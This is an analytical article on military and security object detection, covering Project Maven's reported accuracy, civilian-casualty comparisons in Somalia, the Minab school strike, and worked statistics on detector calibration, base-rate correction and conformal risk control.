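A system can correctly detect a vehicle and classify it as a T-72 tank, but the tank may still belong to an ally, because both NATO armies and their enemies have used the T-72. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a vehicle or a person also depends on facts that may not appear in the image, such as who is inside the vehicle or whether someone is trying to surrender.

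In military target recognition, "identification" can mean recognising what a person is carrying without establishing whether he is a fighter. In a US programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe, a person on foot counted as "identified" once the system had determined whether he was carrying a large weapon or something harmless, such as a plank or a farm tool. A system could do this perfectly and still be unable to distinguish a fighter with a rifle from a farmer carrying one to guard his animals.

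In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. They had help from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies machine learning to drone video and other surveillance. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

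This would count as a true positive in a test of vehicle detection. If Barakat's account is right, the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle, so a higher probability of detection would not have prevented it, and a worse detector might have saved the men by missing the vehicle.

### What is known about Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 and sent its first algorithms to Somalia by the end of that year. Most of what the public knows about their accuracy comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which draws on hundreds of interviews. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, describes how special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human observer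 had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

That seems to contradict an earlier figure. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Both figures could be correct, because "accuracy" might mean recall, precision or the probability of correct classification. If 100 people and vehicles are in view, and the system finds 80 of them but also raises 90 false alarms, its recall is 80% and its precision is 47%.

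Results also varied widely between places. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%.

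These figures are useful as history, but they are hard to compare. A "success rate" of 70% means little without the number of targets, their size in the image and the number of false alarms. Developers have also had years to retrain the models, so the early results are a poor guide to current performance.

Much more information is available about the current system's speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the software that now displays Maven's detections. The software draws a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video, and a human analyst reviews the label. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the software matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS also reports that the United States used the software to help strike more than 1,000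 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its article gives no error rate to support this, and the comparison with the Iraq War cell can't support it either, because a small team might match a large one for speed while making more mistakes. To test the claim, the Pentagon would have to compare the targets each method selected with what was later found at those places.

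### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's joint investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

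Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike to 0.52 accounts for the other 19.

Even that rise is uncertain. The proportions in the last row correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. If the risk per strike had not changed, a difference this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

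The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that requirement and let less senior officers approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths independently of the algorithm. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a separate investigation of 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes.

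December 2017 may also be the wrong starting date for measuring an effect. Special forces disconnected the software at first, so some strikes after that date probably took place without it. Nobody outside the military can exclude those strikes from the comparison, because the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, as Shabibi (2026) explains for Iraq and Syria in *Maven's dawn*.

The death counts are also disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), citing the Guardian, reports that the US military's Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths in its years of operations in Somalia. Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. Using one count instead of the other changes the number of recorded errors far more than any plausible improvement in a detector would.

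Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and concludes only that he found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. The headline, "When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose", is literally true but could easily lead readers to assume that Maven caused the rise. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the records for it.

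### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016.

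In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They say that the base was probably on a list of targets that human analysts had compiled over decades, and that the analysts had either overlooked the school or failed to record it. The school appeared in Iranian business listings. Many critics, however, blamed AI. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the defence secretary how far the military had used AI in Iran.

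This explanation is plausible because planners choose a fixed military base in advance, so they have less need for software to find it. But most of the people who blame the list are unnamed, and some may want to protect a programme they worked on. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, speaks on the record, but his quoted remarks are about the balance between humans and machines and the risk of relying too much on machine output, so they do not establish what happened in Minab.

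If the sources are right, the mistake was an outdated label. The building looked much the same, but it was now a school with its own entrance. A detector trained to find buildings would have found it correctly. Human reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab.

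Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make the error. Software could have helped. Suppose that ten of 5,000 sites on a target list have visibly changed use, and a program that compares images finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Analysts would have to look again at about 260 sites, which is worth doing to find nine that might otherwise be bombed by mistake. But the program would only show that a site had a new wall and gate, and someone would still have to find out that children went through the gate every morning.

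### The case that machines reduce error

The best argument for military target recognition is that people can't look at all the images. CSIS reports that nobody reviewed the footage from some drones that filmed around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2022, one analyst would have needed 85 years to look through a single day's satellite images from Maxar, a commercial company.

A machine can be worse than a human at spotting targets in each image and still find far more of them, because it can process more footage. If analysts can watch 5% of the footage and spot 90% of the targets in it, they find 4.5% of all targets. A detector with 60% recall that processes all the footage finds 60%. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, similarly argues that algorithms can exceed humans in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

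Supporters also argue that better detection would save civilians and friendly troops. A US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who believes the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

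That last claim is too strong. A machine can be worse than a human, and the early Maven models may well have been, since most of their detections were wrong. The military could at least test the Kabul claim by running its current software on the recorded video and counting how many of the civilians it detects. It would also need to run the software on video of strikes where no civilians were present, to count the false alarms.

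It is also hard to compare humans with machines fairly. In one example from the ATR textbook, the software receives 120 detailed frames a second while the human watches 30 coarser ones. The result can depend on how long the person has to decide, how tired they are and whether the room is noisy. Unlike most ATR software, people also learn from the images during a test and do better on later ones.

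The most dangerous error for civilians is failing to see a person near the target. If software detects each person 90% of the time and misses are independent, it will overlook at least one person in a group of four about 34% of the time. A camera also can't count people under a roof. Axadle quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, as saying that a target may be easier to locate at home at night, when his children and other relatives may be there too.

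Faster targeting can also cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy. If 5% of 100 targets a day are mistakes, there are five mistakes a day. With 1,000 targets a day, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep the number at five. The faster system could still be better in other ways, since the extra strikes might shorten a war. But an advocate who promises fewer civilian deaths has to show that the error rate has fallen by a larger factor than the number of strikes has risen.

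A person still makes the final decision. However, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Testing and secrecy

Buyers can't rely on a supplier's results alone. The ATR textbook warns that competitive tests are never perfectly fair, because one company may have built the sensor and another may influence the test site or the requirements. It advises buyers to arrange independent tests and agree beforehand on what counts as a pass.

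The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. It also considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and thinks they may become even weaker. Meanwhile, the deputy defence secretary announced in March 2026 that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which gives it an established place in the defence budget.

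Governments met at the United Nations in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's report, the treaty would not cover software like Maven, which finds targets for people to attack, because the UN definition includes only systems that both select a target and strike it.

Outsiders can check little for themselves. Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, and its budget is classified. When Airwars and The Intercept questioned Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, a spokesperson replied that the company's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures that could be checked.

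Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The most informative test results list performance by condition, and an enemy who knew that a detector struggled with snow, or with tanks that had lost their turrets, would know how to hide from it. But releasing the number of strikes in Somalia that used Maven in 2018, along with the military's own findings on who died, would reveal very little about how to fool the current software and would let outsiders repeat the Airwars comparison properly.

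## Does a confidence score say how likely the detection is to be right?

A guard who answers an alarm often sees a confidence score beside it, such as "rifle 0.90", but this score may not be the probability that the object is a rifle. Training a model to give real targets higher scores than other things does not ensure that nine in ten of its detections at 0.90 are right. The guard therefore cannot rely on the score as a probability when weighing the consequences of a search against those of a missed weapon. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that many studies have found models to be overconfident. Researchers usually attribute this to models being large enough to memorise their training data.

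### Calculating calibration error by hand

Calibration is agreement between scores and observed frequencies. Let *S* be the score, and let *Y* be 1 if the target is there and 0 if it isn't. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, call a model calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

If a detector's confidence scores are calibrated, seven in ten images with a score of 0.7 should contain a target. Calibration applies only to groups of images, because a single image either contains a target or doesn't.

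Suppose a model scores X-ray images of 100 bags, and inspectors then open every bag. To keep the arithmetic simple, the bags in each row all have the same score.

| Score range | Bags | Score | Bags with a weapon | Share with a weapon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 40 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 10 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
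| 0.8–1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of bags in each row:

ECE = 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.10

The confidence scores differ from the actual chance that a bag holds a weapon by ten percentage points on average. High scores tend to be too high and low scores too low. For example, a bag with a score of 0.90 has only a 70% chance of holding a weapon.

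The ECE depends heavily on how the evaluator groups the scores. With all 100 bags in one group, the average score is 0.40 and 38 bags hold a weapon, so the ECE is only 0.02. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. With each bag in its own group, the ECE is 0.35. Even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly with one bag per group, since a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the bag holds a weapon (counted as 1) and by 0.7 if it doesn't (counted as 0).

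Small groups also produce gaps by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten bags a score of 0.5, the share with a weapon will differ from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average. For this reason, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues ignored groups with fewer than eight detections in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). Popordanoska and colleagues avoid groups by estimating a smooth curve. A buyer who receives a single ECE figure should ask for the table used to calculate it, or for a reliability diagram, which plots the same shares against the scores.

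### Why good calibration is not enough

A model that gives every bag a score of 0.38 has an ECE of zero, because 38 of the 100 bags hold a weapon. It is also useless, since any threshold will flag either every bag or none. Average precision has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a weapon, 0 for none), so lower is better. The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.206, and the useless one has 0.236. Replacing each confidence score in the table with the observed share would lower the first model's Brier score to 0.191.

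### From whole images to boxes

For object detectors, Küppers and colleagues apply the usual test of class and overlap to decide which boxes are right. Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) then compares the average score in each group of boxes with the group's precision:

D-ECE = sum over groups of (boxes in group / all boxes) × |precision − average score|

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU limit the same as one that fits perfectly. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore introduced localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) dropped the IoU limit, so that the score should equal the box's IoU.

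The five boxes in the aerial picture of four lorries have an average score of 0.68. With all five in one group and an IoU limit of 0.5, the three measures give different errors.

| Measure | What the average score should equal | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | Precision | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| LaECE | Precision × average IoU of correct boxes | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| LaECE without an IoU limit | Average IoU of all boxes | 0.53 | 0.15 |

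Kuzucu and colleagues prefer their version because the score also carries information about position, but the score is then no longer the probability that an object is there. A lorry that is certainly present could score 0.60 because its box fits loosely. A guard deciding whether to search needs a score calibrated to precision. If the system also has to aim, it needs a second number for position.

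Reducing one measure of calibration error can increase another. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted a detector's scores to match precision, its D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9% but its LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

The IoU limit causes particular trouble with tiny objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies the detection of people in infrared images from drones, where a person may be only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. A box of the right size that is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically has an IoU of 0.30, so it counts as wrong. The paper instead measures correctness by the distance between the predicted and true boxes, on a scale where this box scores 0.87. This measure counted as correct 84% of the boxes that were below the IoU limit and had no other person nearby.

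The new measure may count too many boxes as correct. It ignores the size of the object when the two boxes are the same size, so with a limit of 0.5 it accepts a box that is ten pixels off, even if the person is four pixels wide and the box doesn't touch them. "80% confident" would then mean only an 80% chance that a person is somewhere near the box.

### Which boxes should count?

Many detectors return large numbers of boxes with scores close to zero. Nearly all of these boxes are false, so the gap between their scores and the share that are right is small. Including them lowers the D-ECE and can hide a serious error among the boxes that staff see. If 100 boxes above the alert threshold have an average gap of 0.15, adding 900 boxes with an average score of 0.02, of which 1% are right, cuts the D-ECE from 15% to 2.4% without changing any alerts.

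Researchers therefore usually leave out boxes that score below 0.30. Kuzucu and colleagues object that a fixed cut-off favours some detectors, since one detector had the worst calibration error (D-ECE) of five at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. They instead choose a cut-off for each detector that balances false positives, misses and badly placed boxes. This is fairer for comparing products, but a buyer should measure calibration at the threshold at which the system will raise alerts.

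The evaluator should also measure calibration after the software has removed duplicate boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) cites work by Schwaiger and others, who found that removing duplicates makes calibration worse.

Researchers also disagree about how to average the error. Zhang and Su average it within each image first, arguing that an operator inspects images and that a cluttered image with twenty false boxes should not count twenty times. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) measures the error per real object instead. Averaging by image suits an analyst who looks through still pictures, but a guard who has to answer twenty alerts does twenty times the work of answering one. In Zhang and Su's data, averaging by image rather than by box changed the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

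### An object without a box has no score

Neither D-ECE nor LaECE accounts for misses. Küppers and colleagues point out that calibrating an ordinary detector's scores to recall is impossible, because a missed object has no score to adjust.

Suppose two detectors each search images containing 100 rifles. Detector A returns ten boxes, all with a score of 0.90, and nine are right. Detector B returns 100 boxes with the same score, and 90 are right. Both have a D-ECE of zero, but A misses 91 rifles and B misses ten.

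*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (Conde, Lopes and Premebida, 2023) treats a place with no box as having a score of zero. If there is a rifle there, that zero is badly wrong. One of the paper's measures adds up the squared errors, as the Brier score does, and adds 1 for each missed object. Detector A scores 91.9 and detector B 19.0, where lower is better. The measure separates the two detectors, but the evaluator must already know which objects were missed, so an operator looking at a screen with no boxes still has no estimate of the chance that something is there.

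Real detectors can also be well calibrated and still miss many objects. Co-DETR had the lowest calibration error of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted. At its chosen thresholds, about 90% of its boxes were right, but it found only 77.3% of the objects.

### Four ways to repair scores

The simplest corrections convert the model's scores without changing the model. Developers fit the conversion to labelled images not used in training. Two of the methods work with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9.

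- **Temperature scaling** divides the logarithm of the odds by one number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 9 becomes 3 and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. A score of 0.10 rises to 0.25, and 0.50 stays where it is.
- **Platt scaling** multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another. The addition can lower or raise all scores together, so it can also correct a score of 0.50.
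- **Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. For the 100 bags, it would replace the five scores with 0.15, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70. If only four of the ten bags at 0.70 had held a weapon, it would have merged them with the ten bags at 0.50 and given all 20 a score of 0.45.
- **Training-time losses** change the model itself. Developers add a penalty during training for scores that differ from the correctness of the box.

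Isotonic regression can fit any rising relationship between score and accuracy, but it needs more data than the two scaling methods. Testing it on the images used for fitting would understate its calibration error. For the 100 bags, that test would give an ECE of zero even if the scores were badly calibrated on new bags.

Converting the scores does not help a detector find more weapons. All three conversions keep the scores in the same order, apart from ties, so any threshold on the new scale produces the same detections and misses as some threshold on the old one.

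### Do simple repairs match complex ones?

Kuzucu and colleagues compared the methods on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects, using a detector called D-DETR.

| Method | Type | D-ECE | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 12.8% | 44.1 |
| BPC | Training-time loss | 9.8% | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | Training-time method | 8.7% | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression | Conversion afterwards | 1.3% | 44.1 |
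| Platt scaling | Conversion afterwards | 0.9% | 44.1 |

The simple repairs did much better than the complex ones, and they also worked on older models. Küppers and colleagues tested three conversions on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and each one cut its D-ECE from 19.2% to about 1%.

*Cal-DETR* (2023) had reported the opposite, that its training method beat temperature scaling. Kuzucu and colleagues convincingly explain this by showing that earlier comparisons had fitted the conversion to a different collection of photographs from the one used for testing. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression that way, the D-ECE was 14.2%, worse than with no conversion at all. Some earlier comparisons had also trained the ordinary detector too briefly. With longer training on larger images, plain D-DETR had a D-ECE of 2.9% on street scenes, against 4.0% for Cal-DETR.

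Training can still matter when the definition of a correct box is the problem. In Zhang and Su's infrared images, the BPC loss raised the calibration error from 6.9% to 7.6% for the people who stood out least from the background, because it lowered the scores of boxes that were only a few pixels off. Changing the training target to their distance measure reduced the error, by that measure, and isotonic regression then reduced it further, so the two kinds of repair can work together.

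Scores can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in parts of the image. Suppose that 100 boxes have a score of 0.80, half of them in the middle of the image and half near the edges. If 90% of the central boxes and 70% of the others are right, 80% are right overall, which matches the score. But if the camera watches a gate where people enter at the edge of the view, the scores will be too high for most of them. Küppers and colleagues cut Faster R-CNN's calibration error to 0.9% using scores alone, but it was still 5.1% when they also grouped the boxes by position, though the different groupings mean the two figures are not strictly comparable. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) states that converting scores afterwards does not guarantee that each detection is better calibrated.

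### Detectors that take typed descriptions

Some newer detectors combine vision and language, so an operator can type "a man carrying a long tube" instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The score reflects how well part of the image matches the words. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) shows that the score also depends on the size of the object and the choice of words.

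In a test of three detectors that take text prompts, using eight kinds of everyday object, GroundingDINO's average score was 0.52 for large objects and 0.18 for those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A threshold of 0.476 was low enough to find half of the large objects, but finding half of the small ones required a threshold of 0.129. Less specific prompts also lowered scores. For the same large objects in the same pictures, the average score fell from 0.40 with the exact name, such as "a dog", to 0.19 with "an object".

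Small objects are harder to detect, so some of this difference in scores is justified. Soon and Hsieh found that scores were too low for objects of all sizes, with a larger average gap for small objects (38 percentage points) than for large ones (21 points). But small objects were slightly better calibrated by ECE, at 10.2% against 11.0%. These results are compatible only if the average gaps do not weight each score range by its number of boxes. The evidence that size affects the score is therefore stronger than the evidence that small objects are worse calibrated overall.

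The repair raises the scores of small objects, for example from 0.10 to about 0.17. This cut the expected calibration error for small objects to 4.7%. In images with both large and small objects, the share of small objects detected by the ten highest-scoring boxes rose from 35% to 42%. However, average precision over both sizes fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the repair also raised the scores of false positives.

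Standard calibration methods work on these detectors when labelled examples exist. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, isotonic regression reduced GroundingDINO's localisation-aware error from 13.8% to 7.7%, about the same level as for conventional detectors. But those tests used a fixed list of classes. An operator who types a new phrase has no labelled examples of it, and a calibration fitted to other classes may not hold. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant detection, the same object could score 0.78 with one phrase and 0.15 with another. A police force or army that uses such a detector should fix its phrases in advance and calibrate the scores for each one.

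### Correcting for a changed base rate

Even a well-calibrated score becomes too high when targets are rarer than they were in the calibration images. Developers often calibrate on a collection in which half the images contain a weapon, while at a real checkpoint the share might be one in 1,000.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. In terms of odds, it is

odds that the target is real = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

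The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the model gives that score to real targets than to other things. If targets and harmless things still look the same as before, the ratio does not change. Dividing the equation for the new place by the one for the old place removes it:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a score of 0.95 is accurate where half of the cases are real, a detection with that score has odds of 19 to 1 of being right. Where only one in 1,000 cases is real, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/999, so the detection's odds become 19 × 1/999 = 0.019, which is a probability of about 2%.

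| Score, calibrated where half of cases are real | 1 in 10 real | 1 in 100 real | 1 in 1,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction also changes the thresholds for the concert hall. If one alarm candidate in 1,000 is a gun, the 0.5% chance that justifies a bag search corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.83, and the 75% chance needed to send armed officers corresponds to 0.9997. If scores this high are calibrated, only one detection in 3,000 should be wrong. By the rule of 30, a tester would need about 90,000 independent detections to confirm this, which is more than most security tests are likely to include.

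The new base rate is often uncertain too. If real targets make up one in 500 or one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, the 2% becomes 3.7% or 0.9%. That range is still much more useful than the original 95%. The correction fails if the images themselves change, for example because a new camera makes umbrellas look more like rifles.

The same correction applies to a second model that checks a detector's alerts. Suppose 5% of the alerts are right, and the second model, a vision-language model calibrated on an even mix of true and false alerts, gives an alert a score of 0.90. The odds that the alert is right are 9 × 1/19 = 0.47, which is a 32% chance. If developers calibrated the second model on ordinary photographs, 32% is probably too high, because the detector's false alarms are mostly objects that look like weapons, which the second model may also mistake for weapons.

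### What a "93% match" between two faces means

A "93% match" in a face recognition report is normally a similarity score, though an officer could easily take it to mean a 7% chance of having the wrong person. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers and calculates how close the two lists are. A common measure, the cosine of the angle between them, runs from −1 to 1, and the supplier decides how to display it.

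If two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.86, one supplier might convert the range of −1 to 1 into 0 to 100% and display 93%, while another might display 86%. A cosine of zero would appear as 50% on the first scale, but that doesn't mean there is an even chance that the pictures show the same person. The scales in the British tests vary even more, from NEC's threshold of 0.60 to Idemia's scores in the thousands.

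The same score can also be much stronger evidence for one group than for another. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software had a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. Suppose that, in both groups, one in ten of the women police search for is in the database, and the software finds 99% of those who are. A match above 0.80 would then be right about 99% of the time for White women and 53% for Black women.

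The chance that a match is right also depends on the size of the search. Suppose that 30% of pairs of pictures of the same person score 93% or higher, and only one in 100,000 pairs of different people does, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30,000. If other evidence already gave a suspect an even chance of being the person in the picture, a score that high would raise the chance to more than 99.99%. But in a search of 19 million custody photographs, about 190 pictures of other people would also score 93% or higher. Even if the right person were certain to be in the collection, a picture chosen at random from those high scorers would have only about a 0.2% chance of showing him.

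## Can the rate of missed objects be guaranteed in advance?

A score on a match or detection gives no information about the targets the system missed. However, a developer who has images of real targets can use them to set the alert threshold so that the expected miss rate on future targets stays below a chosen limit. The method works for any model, good or bad. It assumes that the developer's images and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

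### The ranking argument

Suppose a developer wants a scanner to miss at most 1% of guns. The developer has 499 X-ray images of bags that each contain a gun, and the model saw none of these images in training. The model scores every image, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.

The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 499 scores, so the scanner misses four of the developer's own images. A passenger then arrives with a gun in his bag, which makes 500 images in all. The scanner will miss his gun only if its score is below the threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of the 500. If the images are exchangeable, his is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the five lowest is 5/500, or 1%.

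This argument is the basis of conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. In its usual form, the method returns a list of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a model gives a probability for each type of vehicle, and a developer wants the list to leave out the right type at most 10% of the time. For each of 99 held-out vehicles, the developer subtracts the probability of the correct type from 1, then takes the 90th smallest result (90% of 100). If that is 0.70, the software lists every type with a probability of at least 0.30. For a new vehicle with probabilities of 0.55 for a tank, 0.35 for an armoured carrier and 0.10 for a lorry, the list is "tank or armoured carrier".

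### Conformal risk control

An image can contain several targets, and the detector may find only some of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses between "right" and "wrong", such as the share of an image's targets that the detector misses. With *n* held-out images and a loss between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the most selective (highest) threshold for which

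*n* / (*n* + 1) × average loss + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

For the 499 guns, four misses give 4/500 + 1/500 = 1%, which just meets the limit. The next example uses 199 aerial images, each showing at least one lorry, and a limit of 10%.

| Threshold | Average share of lorries missed | Left side of the rule | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.0% | 14.4% | no |
| 0.40 | 9.8% | 10.3% | no |
| 0.30 | 9.0% | 9.5% | yes |
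| 0.20 | 7.1% | 7.6% | yes |

The developer chooses 0.30. A threshold of 0.40 kept the observed loss below 10%, but without enough margin for the next image.

The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who can also see the future image. This developer would choose the highest threshold that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 images within the limit. Each of these images is equally likely to be the future one, so the future image's expected loss at that threshold equals this average and is also within the limit. The real developer doesn't know the future image's loss and assumes the worst, a loss of 1, which adds the term 1/(*n* + 1). The real developer's threshold is therefore the same or lower. Lowering the threshold never increases misses, so the expected loss stays within the limit.

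Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on pictures of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth's pixels that the model missed. They split the pictures at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 pictures to set the threshold and 781 to check it. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

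The rule can also limit the false positive rate, because raising the threshold never adds false alarms. It can't reliably limit the share of alerts that are false, because that share can rise or fall as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss behaves this way, its expected value can exceed the limit by almost any amount. Their repair replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. But a detector's lowest thresholds admit huge numbers of false boxes, so the worst share of false alerts is usually far above any useful limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) examine the theory of losses that can rise or fall with the threshold.

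### Four misses or one?

If many developers each collected 499 gun images and followed the rule, their scanners would miss 1% of guns on average. But a developer who happened to collect unusually clear images would set the threshold too high. About 44% of the scanners would miss more than 1% of guns, and one in 20 would miss more than 1.8%.

Ordinary practice has the same weakness. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and picked a threshold for each that kept the observed error within 5%. The true error exceeded 5% in about half of them. They propose a stricter Neyman-Pearson rule, which keeps the true error within the limit for at least 95% of the data sets that a developer might collect.

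Suppose a threshold misses *k* of the *n* images. The probability that its true miss rate exceeds the limit is at most the probability of *k* or fewer misses in *n* trials with a miss rate exactly at the limit. For 499 images and a limit of 1%, the binomial formula gives these results.

| Misses among the 499 images | Average miss rate on future guns | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
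| 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 44% |

To be 95% sure, the developer can allow only one miss. The threshold must therefore fall from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest, which will usually cause more false alarms.

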